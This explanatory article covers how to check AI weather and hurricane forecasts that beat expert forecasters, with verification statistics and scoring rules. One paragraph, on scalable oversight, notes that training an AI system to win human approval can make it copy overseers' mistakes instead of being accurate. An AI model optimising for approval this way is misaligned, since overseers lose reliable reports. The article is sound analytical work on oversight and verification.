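# Verifying Predictions from Systems That Outperform the Humans Checking Them

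## Why agreement with an expert stops being a good test

A learned model is a computer program that its developers fit to past data instead of writing out its rules or equations. In a few fields, learned models now predict better than the established methods and the experts who rely on them. Weather forecasting is the clearest case, because anyone can compare a forecast with the weather that follows. Engineers also use learned models, as do hydrologists, who study rivers and groundwater.

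People usually check a newcomer's predictions by comparing them with an expert's. When a trainee radiologist reads a scan, a senior colleague reads it again, and any difference counts as the trainee's mistake. This is reasonable while the senior colleague is much better at reading scans. Once the trainee is better, either of them could be wrong when they disagree, and comparing their answers can't show which one is. Meteorologists have faced this problem since about 2022, when the first strong machine-learning models of the atmosphere appeared.

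### Two ways of forecasting the weather

For more than half a century, weather services have forecast with physics-based models, which solve equations for the physical process. Meteorologists call this numerical weather prediction. The program divides the atmosphere into boxes and starts from an estimate of the temperature, wind, humidity and pressure in each. It calculates what those values will be a few minutes later, then repeats the calculation from the new values. Approximate formulas represent anything smaller than a box, such as the air rising inside a single thundercloud. The range of useful forecasts has grown steadily by roughly a day per decade, according to Messori, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*.

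Weather forecasts are usually compared with those of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), an intergovernmental body. Its physics-based model has long produced a single detailed forecast, called HRES, and an ensemble of 50 slightly different forecasts, called ENS. The spread of the ensemble indicates how uncertain the outlook is.

An AI weather model, usually a neural network, learns to forecast the atmosphere from decades of past weather. Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2022) built one such model, GraphCast, at Google DeepMind. It represents the weather at one moment as 227 quantities at each of about a million points around the globe. From the current state and the state six hours ago, it predicts the state six hours ahead. Feeding that prediction back in gives the state at twelve hours, and forty rounds give a ten-day forecast in under a minute on one specialised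 chip. HRES, a conventional physics-based forecast, takes about an hour on a supercomputer.

The developers trained the network on weather data from 1979 to 2017. They ran it on past dates, measured the squared difference between its output and the weather that followed, and adjusted its 36.7 million parameters to reduce that difference, repeating the process about 311,000 times. A physics-based model cannot use an archive this way, so specialists have to find better equations and approximations by hand.

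The archive is a reanalysis, which combines observations with a physics-based model to fill the gaps between measurements from weather stations, balloons, aircraft and satellites. The main reanalysis is ERA5, produced by ECMWF. *The ERA5 global reanalysis* (Hersbach, Bell and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. The system processes past observations in twelve-hour windows, starting each with a first guess from a short forecast based on the previous window. It computes what every instrument should have read if the guess were right, compares that with the actual readings, and adjusts its estimate of the atmosphere at the start of the window until the model's run fits them better. The size of the adjustment depends on the estimated uncertainty of the guess and of the instruments. A new short forecast from the adjusted state then supplies the first guess for the next window.

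### The scores

Lam and colleagues (preprint December 2022, journal version 2023) tested GraphCast on held-out data, which neither the model nor its developers had used before the test. Most of the results are for 2018. The baseline, or method to beat, was HRES. The comparison covered 1,380 targets, each one quantity at one height and one forecast range, and used root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between prediction and outcome. GraphCast had the smaller error on 90% of the targets, and HRES did better mainly in the stratosphere. On one standard measure, which tracks the large-scale pressure pattern about five kilometres up, GraphCast's error was 7 to 14% smaller, a percentage meteorologists call skill.

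AI forecasts next outperformed ENS. *Probabilistic weather forecasting with machine learning* (Price, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2024) presented GenCast, an AI weather model that generates many possible futures from the same starting point. The paper compared GenCast's 50 forecasts with ENS's 50 for 2019, using a score that rewards a set of forecasts for assigning the right probabilities to what happened. GenCast did significantly better on 97.2% of 1,320 targets. Price and colleagues caution that these targets overlap, since tomorrow's temperature at one height is closely related to the temperature at the next height up, so the percentage is a summary and should not be read as the result of 1,320 independent tests.

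By 2025, GenCast had become the baseline for a newer model in *Skillful joint probabilistic weather forecasting from marginals* (2025). ECMWF has built its own AI weather model, AIFS, which Dunstan, Strickson and colleagues credit in *FastNet* (2025) as the first to exceed the centre's physics-based model on every variable. Messori and colleagues find that AI weather models predict the paths of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models, but often do worse on their strength, and do worse on weather that breaks historical records.

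### How a learned model can beat the model behind its data

AI weather models learned from ERA5, which comes partly from a physics-based model in the same family as HRES. Many meteorologists have asked how the AI models could be better than the physics-based model behind their training data. Martin and Lin (2026) interviewed 18 forecasters and meteorologists for *Regimes of Scale in AI Meteorology*, and ten raised the dependence on ERA5. One called it "a model training a model", and several thought that AI weather models could at best approximate the physics-based ones.

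That conclusion doesn't follow, because the networks trained on reanalysis, which combines the physics-based model's forecasts with observations. Suppose the model runs 2 degrees too warm along some coast. The first guess for each window is then about 2 degrees too warm there. Thermometer readings are lower, so the fitting step pulls the estimate most of the way back, say to half a degree too warm. After four decades, a network that reproduces the archive will be half a degree too warm along that coast, while the physics-based model would still be 2 degrees too warm. (The numbers are invented, but Hersbach and colleagues describe the mechanism.) GraphCast's training also pushed it toward the observations, because in the last phase its developers measured errors up to three days ahead, and ERA5 takes in six new windows of observations in that time.

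Some of those observations come from after the moment being reconstructed. ERA5's windows run from 09:00 to 21:00 UTC and from 21:00 to 09:00, so its estimate for noon can use readings taken up to nine hours later, which no forecaster working at noon has. These later readings make the archive a more accurate target than any estimate available at the time, which helps with training but complicates testing. Lam and colleagues found that GraphCast's forecasts improve visibly, even at long range, when they start from the noon and midnight states. To keep the comparison with HRES fair, they started GraphCast from the 06:00 and 18:00 states, for which ERA5 uses observations from no more than three hours ahead, as HRES does.

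In *Model Training, Data Assimilation, and Forecast Experiments with a Hybrid Atmospheric Model*, Elliott, Arcomano and colleagues (2025) directly tested whether a learned component can outdo its source, using an experiment in which they knew the truth because they chose it. They treated ERA5 as the real atmosphere, generated noisy artificial observations from about 11% of the grid locations, and used SPEEDY, a simple physics-based model, to estimate the full state every six hours. They then trained a hybrid, SPEEDY plus a learned component, on nearly three decades of those imperfect estimates, and used it in place of SPEEDY to estimate the state over a test year.

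High in the atmosphere, the hybrid's temperature estimates had 17.9% less error than SPEEDY's. Training on the truth would have reduced the error by 35.3%, so the hybrid achieved about half of the possible gain. In the lowest layer, where SPEEDY's approximations are crude, the hybrid was 2.4% worse than SPEEDY, and a second round of training, on the hybrid's own estimates, made it 13.5% worse. A model can therefore surpass the source of its training data, though by a limited amount and not everywhere. The hybrid also includes SPEEDY, so the experiment is similar to the GraphCast case but not equivalent to it.

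The developers of Nested-EAGLE, an American weather model, trained it on a coarse global estimate of the atmosphere with a more detailed estimate for the United States set inside it. They then started some forecasts from the coarse estimate alone, so those forecasts began with its errors. Large errors over the Great Plains and the coastlines were gone within the first six-hour step. *Bridging short- and medium-range weather forecasting with machine learning* (2026) suggests that the model had learned to remove them.

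Where observations are sparse, little corrects the physics-based model, so its errors pass into the archive and then into any model trained on it. *Using machine learning to correct model error in data assimilation* (2020) warns that a small correction can mean either that the model is very good or that observations are missing. *HealDA* (2026) points out that the leading AI weather models GraphCast and GenCast still need a physics-based system to estimate the current state of the atmosphere before they can start.

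### What agreement measures

Now imagine that someone had judged GraphCast by how closely it matched HRES. A little algebra shows what would have gone wrong.

Write a model's prediction as the outcome plus the model's error, and an expert's prediction as the outcome plus the expert's error. Subtract one from the other and the outcome drops out, leaving only the difference between the two errors. Squaring that difference and averaging over many cases gives the mean squared disagreement:

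D² = s_m² + s_h² − 2r · s_m · s_h

Here s_m is the typical size (RMSE) of the model's errors, s_h is the typical size of the human expert's errors, and r is the correlation between the two, assuming each set of errors averages zero. The correlation is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when the model and the expert always miss in the same direction and in proportion.

Suppose an expert's typical error is 10 units. A model with a typical error of 6, uncorrelated with the expert's, has a mean squared disagreement with the expert of 36 + 100 = 136, so it typically differs from the expert by about 11.7. A second model imitates the expert. Its typical error is also 10, and its errors correlate with the expert's at r = 0.9, so its mean squared disagreement is 100 + 100 − 180 = 20, a typical difference of about 4.5. The imitator agrees with the expert much more closely, even though it is a much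 worse predictor than the first model. It also agrees more closely than a perfect predictor would, since a perfect predictor would typically differ from the expert by 10.

| Predictor | Own error | Correlation with the expert's errors | Typical disagreement with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model | 6 | 0 | 11.7 |
| Imitator | 10 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| Perfect predictor | 0 | none | 10 |

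To match the imitator's score, the model with error 6 would need its errors to have a correlation of about 0.97 with the expert's. It would have to make nearly all the same mistakes as the expert, though the mistakes would be smaller.

The formula also shows when agreement is a sound test. If the expert's error falls from 10 to 1 and nothing else changes, the better model's disagreement with the expert is about 6.1 and the imitator's is about 9.1, which ranks them correctly. When the expert is good enough, disagreement is nearly equal to error. The ranking is also correct, however poor the expert, if every candidate's errors are unrelated to the expert's, because the expert's error then adds the same amount to each squared disagreement. This second condition is hard to meet, because a model that learned from an expert's answers will share many of the expert's mistakes, and so may one that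 learned from the same data or textbooks.

Knowing how good the expert is doesn't help much either. If the expert's error is 10 and a model disagrees with the expert by 11.7, the model's own error could be anything from 1.7 to 21.7, depending on how the two errors are correlated, which nobody can calculate without the outcomes. Once the outcomes are known, anyone can compare both predictors with them and find that the model's error is 6 and the expert's is 10, without using the expert's opinion to judge the model.

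### Four situations

So a great deal depends on whether the outcome, or ground truth, is available, and when.

Some predictions can soon be checked against what happened. A ten-day weather forecast can be checked after ten days, and new forecasts are made all the time. Even so, they provide less evidence than their number suggests. GraphCast's test year supplied about 730 forecasts, but because neighbouring days resemble each other, Lam and colleagues estimated that these were worth between 16 and 501 independent ones, depending on the target.

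Some predictions can't be checked until long after people have acted on them. For example, governments will have decided which dams to build decades before anyone can check a projection of rainfall in the 2080s. Until then, people can test the method on past data or shorter-range predictions and hope that success there carries over.

In other cases, people can measure the outcome if they pay for it. An engineer with a learned model of the air flow around a wing can build the wing and test it in a wind tunnel. Nobody can afford to do this for every prediction, so the choice of which ones to test matters a good deal.

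Some outcomes never become known. Nobody recorded the air temperature over an empty stretch of the Southern Ocean on a given day in 1850, and nobody can measure it now. Nor can anyone observe the effects of a policy that a government rejected. If an AI system answers such questions better than any human could, people have neither a known outcome nor a reliable expert to check its answers against.

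AI safety researchers call their work on this last problem scalable oversight. It develops methods, such as staged debates between AI systems, that are meant to let people supervise AI on tasks they cannot judge well unaided. A person's approval of an answer is often a form of agreement with an expert, so training a system to win approval can make it more like the imitator in the table.

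## Scoring hurricane forecasts after the storm

The US National Hurricane Center issues the official hurricane forecasts for the Atlantic and the eastern North Pacific. Each year it scores its forecasters and the computer models they consult, and publishes the results. In the 2025 season its forecasters used AI weather models in live operations for the first time. One of those models, from Google DeepMind, predicted storm paths better than the forecasters did at most lead times.

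### From forecast to score

While a storm is active, the centre issues a forecast every six hours. Each forecast gives the position of the storm's centre and the strongest sustained wind, called the intensity, at eight times between 12 and 120 hours ahead. After the season, staff compare each forecast with the "best track", their reconstruction of the storm's actual position and intensity.

*Forecast Verification Report* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) defines the error of a track forecast as the distance over the earth's surface between the predicted position and the best-track position, in nautical miles (1.85 kilometres each). The error of an intensity forecast is the difference between the predicted and best-track wind speeds, in knots (nautical miles per hour). A forecast counts only if the storm was a tropical or subtropical cyclone both when the forecast began and at the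 time being forecast.

Some storms are much easier to forecast than others, so the centre also calculates skill:

skill (%) = 100 × (e_b − e_f) / e_b

Here e_f is the error of the forecast and e_b is the error of a baseline. For track, the baseline is CLIPER5, a statistical model that predicts a storm's track from its current motion and the behaviour of past storms, with no information about the state of the atmosphere. In the Atlantic in 2025, CLIPER5 missed by an average of 293.6 nautical miles at 72 hours and the official forecast missed by 85.2, so the official forecast's skill was 100 × 208.4 / 293.6, or 71%. A skill of zero means the forecast was as accurate as CLIPER5, and a negative skill means it was less accurate.

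Forecast skill can improve even when forecast error grows. At 120 hours, the official intensity error in the Atlantic averaged 20.4 knots in 2025, up from 13.6 over the previous five years. But the error of the intensity baseline, a statistical model called Decay-SHIFOR5, nearly doubled, from 19.9 to 37.8 knots. Skill, the percentage improvement over that baseline, therefore rose from 32% to 46%. The storms were harder to predict in 2025, and the forecasters handled them better than the raw error suggests.

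A baseline measures forecast difficulty only roughly. Between 1990 and 2009, CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, but only 23% at 120 hours. Cangialosi and colleagues consider CLIPER5 a fair standard for a whole season but a poor one for a single storm.

When staff compare models, they use only the cases where all of them produced a forecast. Otherwise, a model that was missing during a difficult storm would look better than it was. This restriction changes the results slightly. For example, the official 120-hour error in the Atlantic was 162.0 nautical miles over all 64 forecasts that counted, and 168.5 over the 59 in the comparison. Staff leave out any model that was available less than two-thirds of the time, to keep the sample from shrinking too far.

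The centre's staff also score each model in the form that forecasters could have used. The American global model's noon run finishes about an hour after the centre publishes its noon forecast, so the staff score the 06:00 run instead, shifted to match the storm's observed position at noon.

People at the same centre draw the best track and deliberately smooth out short wobbles in the storm's path, so it is not a raw measurement. Even when a clear eye shows where a hurricane is, the best track may place it five to ten miles away. That discrepancy matters for official 12-hour forecasts, which miss by about 20 nautical miles, but hardly matters for 120-hour forecasts.

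Forecasters draw the best track, the line used to score their own forecasts, so they could in principle favour themselves. The DeepMind model may have a similar advantage, because its developers trained it on an international archive of best tracks and it could have learned the habits of the people who draw them.

### The 2025 results

Official track errors in the Atlantic ran from 20 nautical miles at 12 hours to 162 at 120 hours, smaller than the five-year average at every range. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecasts set accuracy records from 24 hours onward. The table compares the official forecasts with the DeepMind model, whose ensemble of forecasts the centre averaged before scoring. The table leaves out the first two Atlantic storms and the first five Pacific ones because the model was not yet available.

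| Hours ahead | Atlantic, official | Atlantic, DeepMind | Eastern Pacific, official | Eastern Pacific, DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20.4 | 19.6 | 18.0 | 18.3 |
| 24 | 31.1 | 26.4 | 27.3 | 27.5 |
| 48 | 49.2 | 41.4 | 41.1 | 38.7 |
| 72 | 81.4 | 66.5 | 52.6 | 45.3 |
| 96 | 113.9 | 111.7 | 77.8 | 56.7 |
| 120 | 168.5 | 173.1 | 111.9 | 87.3 |

*Average track error in nautical miles, 2025.*

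Cangialosi and colleagues write that the model "slightly outperformed" the official forecast in the Atlantic from 12 to 72 hours. At 72 hours, the model's skill was 77% and the forecasters' was 72%, which fits "slightly", but the model's error was 18% smaller than theirs. Skill is measured relative to CLIPER5, and both forecasts were so far ahead of it that even a sizeable difference in error between them amounts to only a few points of skill. At 96 and 120 hours, the two were about level.

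In the eastern Pacific, by contrast, the model and the forecasters were nearly equal up to 36 hours, and the model was more accurate after that. Its error was 27% smaller than the forecasters' at 96 hours and 22% smaller at 120, even though the official forecasts that season were the best on record at those ranges.

Averaging could explain part of the model's advantage, but it doesn't seem to explain all of it. The average of many forecasts usually has a smaller error than any one of them, and the average of the American ensemble has the same benefit. Yet it missed by 100.4 nautical miles at 72 hours in the Atlantic, compared with 66.5 for DeepMind.

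The model and the official forecast were more evenly matched on intensity. In the Atlantic, the model had the smaller error at 36, 48 and 60 hours, tied at 72, and was worse at the other four ranges. In the eastern Pacific, the official forecast was better at every range. *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game*, from the Miami television station Local 10, credits the model with beating the official Atlantic intensity forecast at most ranges, but the centre's table shows that it did so at only three of the eight.

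These samples are small. The 59 Atlantic forecasts at 120 hours came from eleven storms at most, and many were made six hours apart for the same storm, so one storm can shift a season's average. According to Local 10, Hurricane Melissa alone, in October 2025, raised the American global model's Atlantic track errors by roughly 20 to 30% four to seven days ahead.

### Why the early reports sounded stronger

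Early news reports described a clearer win for the model. In November 2025, Local 10's *This hurricane season two forecast models stand out* (2025) reported that it had outperformed the official track forecasts for the year, and Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025) ranked it first of eleven models and also ahead of the official forecast.

Most of the difference comes from the sample. Local 10 used figures from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the hurricane centre, who had pooled the Atlantic and the eastern Pacific. When the centre's final figures are pooled the same way, weighted by the number of forecasts, the model is ahead at all eight ranges. At 120 hours, its average error is about 134 nautical miles, against 143 for the official forecast. The model's large lead in the Pacific outweighs its small deficit in the Atlantic, so the deficit is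 visible only when the two basins are reported separately.

The best tracks also changed. *2025 NHC Verification Report Preview* (Cangialosi, Martinez and Papin, 2025) relied partly on positions that staff estimated while the storms were active, and counted 246 Atlantic forecasts. The final count was 240, which excludes forecasts for systems that staff later decided had not been tropical cyclones at the time. The preview also made more reserved claims than the press, reporting only that "a few experimental models" had smaller errors at some ranges.

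Several of the people who did this scoring have also worked with Google. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) lists Franklin, Cangialosi and Martinez among the co-authors of the paper on the model, so an outside check is useful. Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami who is not on that list, made a preliminary calculation for the Atlantic. TechSpot reports that he found 120-hour errors of 165 nautical miles for DeepMind and 360 for the American global model. The centre's final figures were 173 and 362.

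The live 2025 season was also a harder test than Google DeepMind's own. The company tried the model on storms from 2023 and 2024 and found its three-day forecasts about as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts. The model made its 2025 forecasts before anyone knew the outcomes, whereas developers testing on past storms can make many choices with the results in view.

### The 2026 season so far

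The model's lead has grown since. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports Franklin's figures up to 6 September for the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific combined. The model's track error was as much as 30% smaller than that of the official forecast at five days. Its intensity forecasts were about as accurate as the human forecasters'. The most accurate intensity forecasts came from HCCA, a weighted combination of models that corrects for their past biases.

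Hurricane Isaias struck Destin, Florida, on 9 October. The main physics-based models had at first favoured a landfall farther west, toward Louisiana and Mississippi, while the DeepMind model pointed to the Florida panhandle from the start. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) describes a comparison by the weather company HurriLab. Three days ahead, the DeepMind model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours, while the European and American physics-based ensembles predicted it a day or more too late. AI ensembles from the same two forecasting centres also predicted the storm's track much better than their physics-based counterparts.

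HurriLab is not neutral, since its founder, Wallace Hogsett, led the adoption of AI models at the hurricane centre and co-wrote DeepMind's paper. But Michael Brennan, the centre's director, agrees with HurriLab about the track. He told Meszaros (2026), in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*, that the model was best at predicting Isaias's path but worse than the centre's blended forecast at predicting the storm's strength.

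In mid-October the model's track forecasts were still more accurate than the official ones for the season as a whole. The season has now ended, but these figures remain preliminary because the centre doesn't publish its full report until spring.

Franklin's September figures also depend heavily on the Pacific, since the Atlantic had not had a hurricane when he compiled them. NOAA's *Hurricane season wrap-up* (2026) lists ten named storms in the Atlantic, of which only Isaias became a hurricane, while Commander's *NOAA Appears to Signal Hurricane Season Is Over* (2026) lists 20 named storms and ten hurricanes in the eastern Pacific. In 2025 the model's five-day error was 22% smaller than the official forecast's in the eastern Pacific but slightly larger in the Atlantic. The 30% lead in 2026 may therefore come mainly from Pacific storms and show little about the model's accuracy in the Atlantic.

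The developers may also have replaced a version of the model by the time the centre publishes its final score. In September 2025, partway through the season, Google changed the software that tracks storms in the model's output, and it has since released further updates and a much larger ensemble. Lowry told Meszaros that developers can update AI models within weeks or months, whereas physics-based models change once a year at best.

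### Good on track, no skill on intensity

A good score on one output is weak evidence of skill on another. Local 10 reported that AIFS, ECMWF's AI weather model, had smaller track errors than the official forecast across the two oceans in 2025. But it had essentially no skill at forecasting intensity, where the statistical baseline did as well or better.

Part of the reason is that AIFS divides the globe into cells about 28 kilometres across, which are too coarse to represent the compact core where a hurricane's strongest winds blow. Its training, which rewards a small average squared error, weakens the storm further. When the core could end up in any of several neighbouring places, the forecast with the smallest expected squared error spreads the wind over all of them. The resulting storm is too broad and too weak but still centred in about the right place. ECMWF's *Evaluating training strategies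 in tropical cyclone forecasts* reports that this smoothing helps the track forecasts but causes the underestimated extremes.

The DeepMind model's grid is just as coarse. But its developers trained it on the records of nearly 5,000 past storms as well as on atmospheric data, so it learned to predict maximum winds directly. Google DeepMind still calls it an open research question how the model can be so accurate at that resolution.

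ECMWF has since tried to correct AIFS's intensity forecasts without changing AIFS itself. In *Improving tropical cyclone intensity forecasts with a simple AI correction*, Maier-Gerber, Cook and colleagues (2026) trained a second system to predict the intensity errors. One part of the system applies decision trees to summary figures from the AIFS forecast, such as the predicted track and intensity. The other part is a neural network that uses the predicted wind, temperature and humidity around the storm. Together they estimate the error, and the system adjusts the forecast by that amount.

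The developers trained the correction on storms from 2016 to 2024 and tested it on 2025:

| Global test on 2025 storms | AIFS alone | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias in wind speed | about −29 knots | about −2 knots |
| Average error | about three times larger | about 11 knots |
| Average error during rapid intensification | about 70 knots | about 23 knots |

Rapid intensification means a rise in wind speed of at least 30 knots within 24 hours. After correction, the errors were statistically indistinguishable from those of Google's model. This is good evidence that the weakness was systematic and that the correction removes most of it, although the forecasts still underestimated the worst storms.

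This was a back-test, though, so even though the 2025 storms were not used in training, everyone involved could already know how badly AIFS had done on them. The correction was not yet running in real time when Maier-Gerber and colleagues described it in August, and it covered only the single AIFS forecast. Forecasters use the AI ensemble more than the single forecast, and Lowry advised readers to remain wary of the ensemble's intensities.

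Hurricane forecasters already knew that track and intensity need separate scores, because ECMWF's physics-based model, like AIFS, does well on track but poorly on intensity. In the Atlantic in 2025, the physics-based model was among the better models on track at four and five days, but its 48-hour intensity error was 24.3 knots against the baseline's 22.9, a skill of −6%. An expert who would never have used that model for intensity had good reason to be just as cautious with AIFS.

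For rapid intensification, the centre uses the critical success index, which divides the number of correct warnings by the total of correct warnings, misses and false alarms. A score that ignored false alarms would favour a forecaster who always predicted rapid intensification. For the Atlantic storms of 2025 that intensified rapidly, the official forecasts scored higher than all the models, including DeepMind's. Local 10 reports that among models that give probabilities, DeepMind's ensemble was the best two to three days ahead but did poorly at shorter ranges.

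### What forecasters add once a model beats them

Hogsett made the hurricane centre's case for keeping experts while he was still its science officer. In the National Weather Service's *A Q&A with NHC Science Operation Officer Wallace Hogsett*, he called the official forecast "the most skillful and consistent", better than any individual model. Asked whether AI would replace forecasters, he answered with "a resounding 'no'".

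The claim about skill holds for the Atlantic track averages of 2023 to 2025, which do not include the DeepMind model. For track in 2025 alone, the centre's own report contradicts it. Most of the case for experts rests on things other than track accuracy, which would be weak support on its own.

A model's predicted track can swing one way and then back between runs six hours apart. Forecasters move the official track gradually until they can see whether a shift will last, because a county can't easily call off an evacuation and then order it again. Lowry writes that the centre knowingly gives up some accuracy to keep its forecasts steady. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed close to Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's track errors were much smaller than those of the official forecast, but its early forecasts jumped around far more.

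The centre also measures how much its forecasts change from one cycle to the next. From 2023 to 2025, its four- and five-day Atlantic track forecasts changed less than those of the leading physics-based models and combinations of models. A program could also produce steady forecasts by averaging successive runs, but it is harder to decide when a sudden jump between runs reflects real new information about the storm.

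Forecasters also weigh several models against each other, and a less accurate source can still improve the result. In the earlier example, the model has a typical error of 6 and the expert has a typical error of 10. If their errors are unrelated, a weighted average that gives the expert about a quarter of the weight has a typical error of 5.1, which is better than the model alone. With the right weights, adding the expert's view helps whenever the correlation between their errors is below 6/10, the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger.

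To get that benefit, people need past outcomes to work out the weights. The benefit disappears if the expert mostly copies the model, because the two then make similar errors. Forecasters could see the DeepMind model's forecasts for most of 2025, yet their own track forecasts were less accurate than the model's at most ranges. In hindsight, they gave the model too little weight, but they could hardly have known that during its first season. McNoldy told Meszaros that new models usually take years to refine.

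Forecasters also do work that the model's output does not cover. Brennan stresses the step from forecasting the storm to forecasting its hazards, such as flooding from the sea, which people have to act on. The centre's staff also help decide where to gather data. Reinhart, in *2025 Hurricane Season Summary & Challenges*, describes flights that circled two neighbouring systems, the future hurricanes Humberto and Imelda, on the same mission to give the models better information. AI models also benefit, because they start from an estimate of the current atmosphere that depends on such observations.

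Forecasters also need to know when to distrust DeepMind's model. Franklin, whose figures established its reputation, told KION that AI models are "kind of a black box" to forecasters like him, and that DeepMind's had done better on some storms than on others. Forecasters can sometimes trace a physics-based model's bad forecast to a process it simulates poorly. To judge DeepMind's model, they rely mainly on its record, which covers two seasons and may be a poor guide to a storm unlike any in its training data.

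Hurricane Melissa shows how forecasters and AI models can work together. Four days before landfall, the official forecast put a major hurricane over western Jamaica, and its position was off by only 11 nautical miles. According to Reinhart, DeepMind's track forecasts were as good as the official ones or slightly better. The official intensity forecasts were better than every model's up to 96 hours ahead. Forecasters predicted landfall at Category 5, the highest category, almost three days in advance. Cangialosi and colleagues credit AI ensembles and better regional physics-based models with giving forecasters the confidence to issue such aggressive forecasts.

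## How the choice of score and reference data changes the verdict

Hurricane forecasters mostly agree on how to score a track, but other weather is harder to score. Two careful researchers can rank the same models in opposite orders using the same year of weather, because they chose different scoring formulas, cases, records of what happened, or baselines.

### Why RMSE favours blurred forecasts

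Suppose a model correctly predicts a storm with winds of 20 metres per second but puts it one grid cell too far east, and the air is otherwise calm. The squared error is 20² = 400 in the cell where the model put the storm, plus another 400 in the cell where the storm occurred. Meteorologists call this the double penalty. A model that predicted no storm would have a total squared error of 400, so root-mean-square error (RMSE) ranks it above the model that misplaced the storm by one cell.

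Vague forecasts score even better. Suppose the 20 m/s storm is equally likely to strike any of four neighbouring cells. Predicting the full storm in one cell gives an expected squared error of 600, because three guesses in four are wrong and each wrong guess gives an error of 800. Predicting calm everywhere gives 400. Predicting 5 m/s in all four cells gives 15² + 3 × 5² = 300, the lowest possible expected error, even though a light wind across all four cells will certainly not happen.

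Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025), in *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, give a general version. Choose units in which the weather's natural variability (its standard deviation) is 1. If a forecast has variability σ and its correlation with the outcome is ρ, its expected squared error is

σ² + 1 − 2σρ

An unbiased forecast has the smallest expected squared error when σ, its standard deviation divided by that of the observations, equals ρ, its correlation with them. With a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with realistic variability (σ = 1) has an expected squared error of 0.8 times the observed variance. Shrinking its departures from the average by 40% lowers this to 0.64, which makes the RMSE about 11% smaller without any better knowledge of the weather.

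A physics-based model can't lower its RMSE by blurring its forecasts, because its equations keep producing storms of roughly natural strength. A network trained to reduce squared error can, which is part of the reason ECMWF's AI model AIFS makes hurricanes too weak. Some of the AI models' lead on RMSE could therefore come from blurring. GraphCast's developers tested this by repeating their comparison with optimally blurred forecasts, and found that blurring alone did not explain the lead.

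Subich and colleagues removed the incentive by training GraphCast further with a different formula, which penalises a forecast separately for having too little variation at a given scale and for putting that variation in the wrong place. The original model's five-day forecasts lost a quarter of the natural energy even in features about 1,250 km across, while the retrained model kept realistic variation down to about 160 km. In five-day forecasts of Hurricane Ian for 28 September 2022, both versions placed the storm within about 125 km of its actual position, but the original made it far too weak.

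Forecasts can be sharper with little loss of accuracy. Dunstan and colleagues tried the same change on their own model, FastNet, and found that on its own it could slightly worsen RMSE. When they also penalised errors in how quickly conditions change from place to place, FastNet kept nearly the same RMSE and much more of the fine detail. But developers still train new models on plain squared error. The Swiss model in *Varda-single-1.0* (2026) forecasts at a resolution of one kilometre but still underestimates peak rain and wind over mountains.

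### Scores for probabilities

Single-number forecasts have a related problem, because the best number depends on the score. In *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*, Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues (2025) simulated 10,000 cases and compared forecasts based on the same information. One was the average of the possible outcomes, one was the median, and one was the value that the outcome had a 10% chance of exceeding.

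| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | 90% quantile score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 |

*Lower is better. The quantile score penalises a forecast nine times as heavily for being too low as for being too high.*

Each forecast does best on one score, though none contains more information than the others. The usual solution is to ask for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters can't expect to improve their score by reporting anything other than what they believe.

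The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The score is proper, meaning that forecasters expect the lowest penalty when they report the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes there is a 30% chance of rain expects a penalty of 0.21 for saying 30% and 0.30 for saying 0%. If the score used the absolute difference instead, the expected penalties would be 0.42 and 0.30, so the forecaster would do better by saying 0%.

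The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) extends the Brier score to quantities such as temperature or wind speed:

CRPS(F, y) = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz

Here F(z) is the probability that the forecast gives to a value of z or less, y is the outcome, and 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if y ≤ z and 0 otherwise. The CRPS is, in effect, the sum of the Brier scores at every possible threshold. For a single-number forecast, it equals the absolute error.

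The storm in one of four cells shows what the CRPS repairs:

| Forecast | Expected squared error | Expected CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| Full storm in one chosen cell | 600 | 30 |
| Calm everywhere | 400 | 20 |
| 5 m/s in all four cells | 300 | 30 |
| 25% chance of the full storm in each cell | 300 (scored by its average) | 15 |

*Totals over the four cells, for a storm of 20 m/s.*

The honest probabilities and the blur get the same squared error, because both average 5 m/s. The honest forecast clearly gets the best CRPS. But the CRPS scores each cell separately, so an ensemble that puts exactly one storm in every forecast would score the same as one that scatters storms at random, with none in some forecasts and three in others.

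People who act on probabilities also need them to be calibrated, meaning that events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time. Calibration alone is easy to achieve, because a forecaster could simply announce the long-run frequency of rain every morning. A proper score rewards both calibration and informative forecasts, so a forecast can score well overall even if its probabilities are poorly calibrated. Meteorologists therefore check calibration separately.

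Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, compared how often unusual heat was forecast over land in 2022 with how often it occurred. They defined unusual heat as a temperature above the local 90th percentile for that month and hour. It occurred 1.14 times as often as raw three-day forecasts from ENS, the European physics-based ensemble, had predicted. For two AI ensembles, the operational version of GenCast and Google DeepMind's WeatherNext 2, the observed frequency was within about 6% of the forecast.

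Single forecasts such as GraphCast's and HRES's contain no probabilities to score. Once the outcomes are known, Gneiting and colleagues therefore convert each model's forecasts into the probabilities that would have given the best CRPS, provided only that a higher forecast never implies lower outcomes. They call this score the potential CRPS. All the forecasts in their simulation get the same value, 3.52, as they should. On real weather, GraphCast still beats HRES, which is good evidence that its lead doesn't depend on having been trained on squared error.

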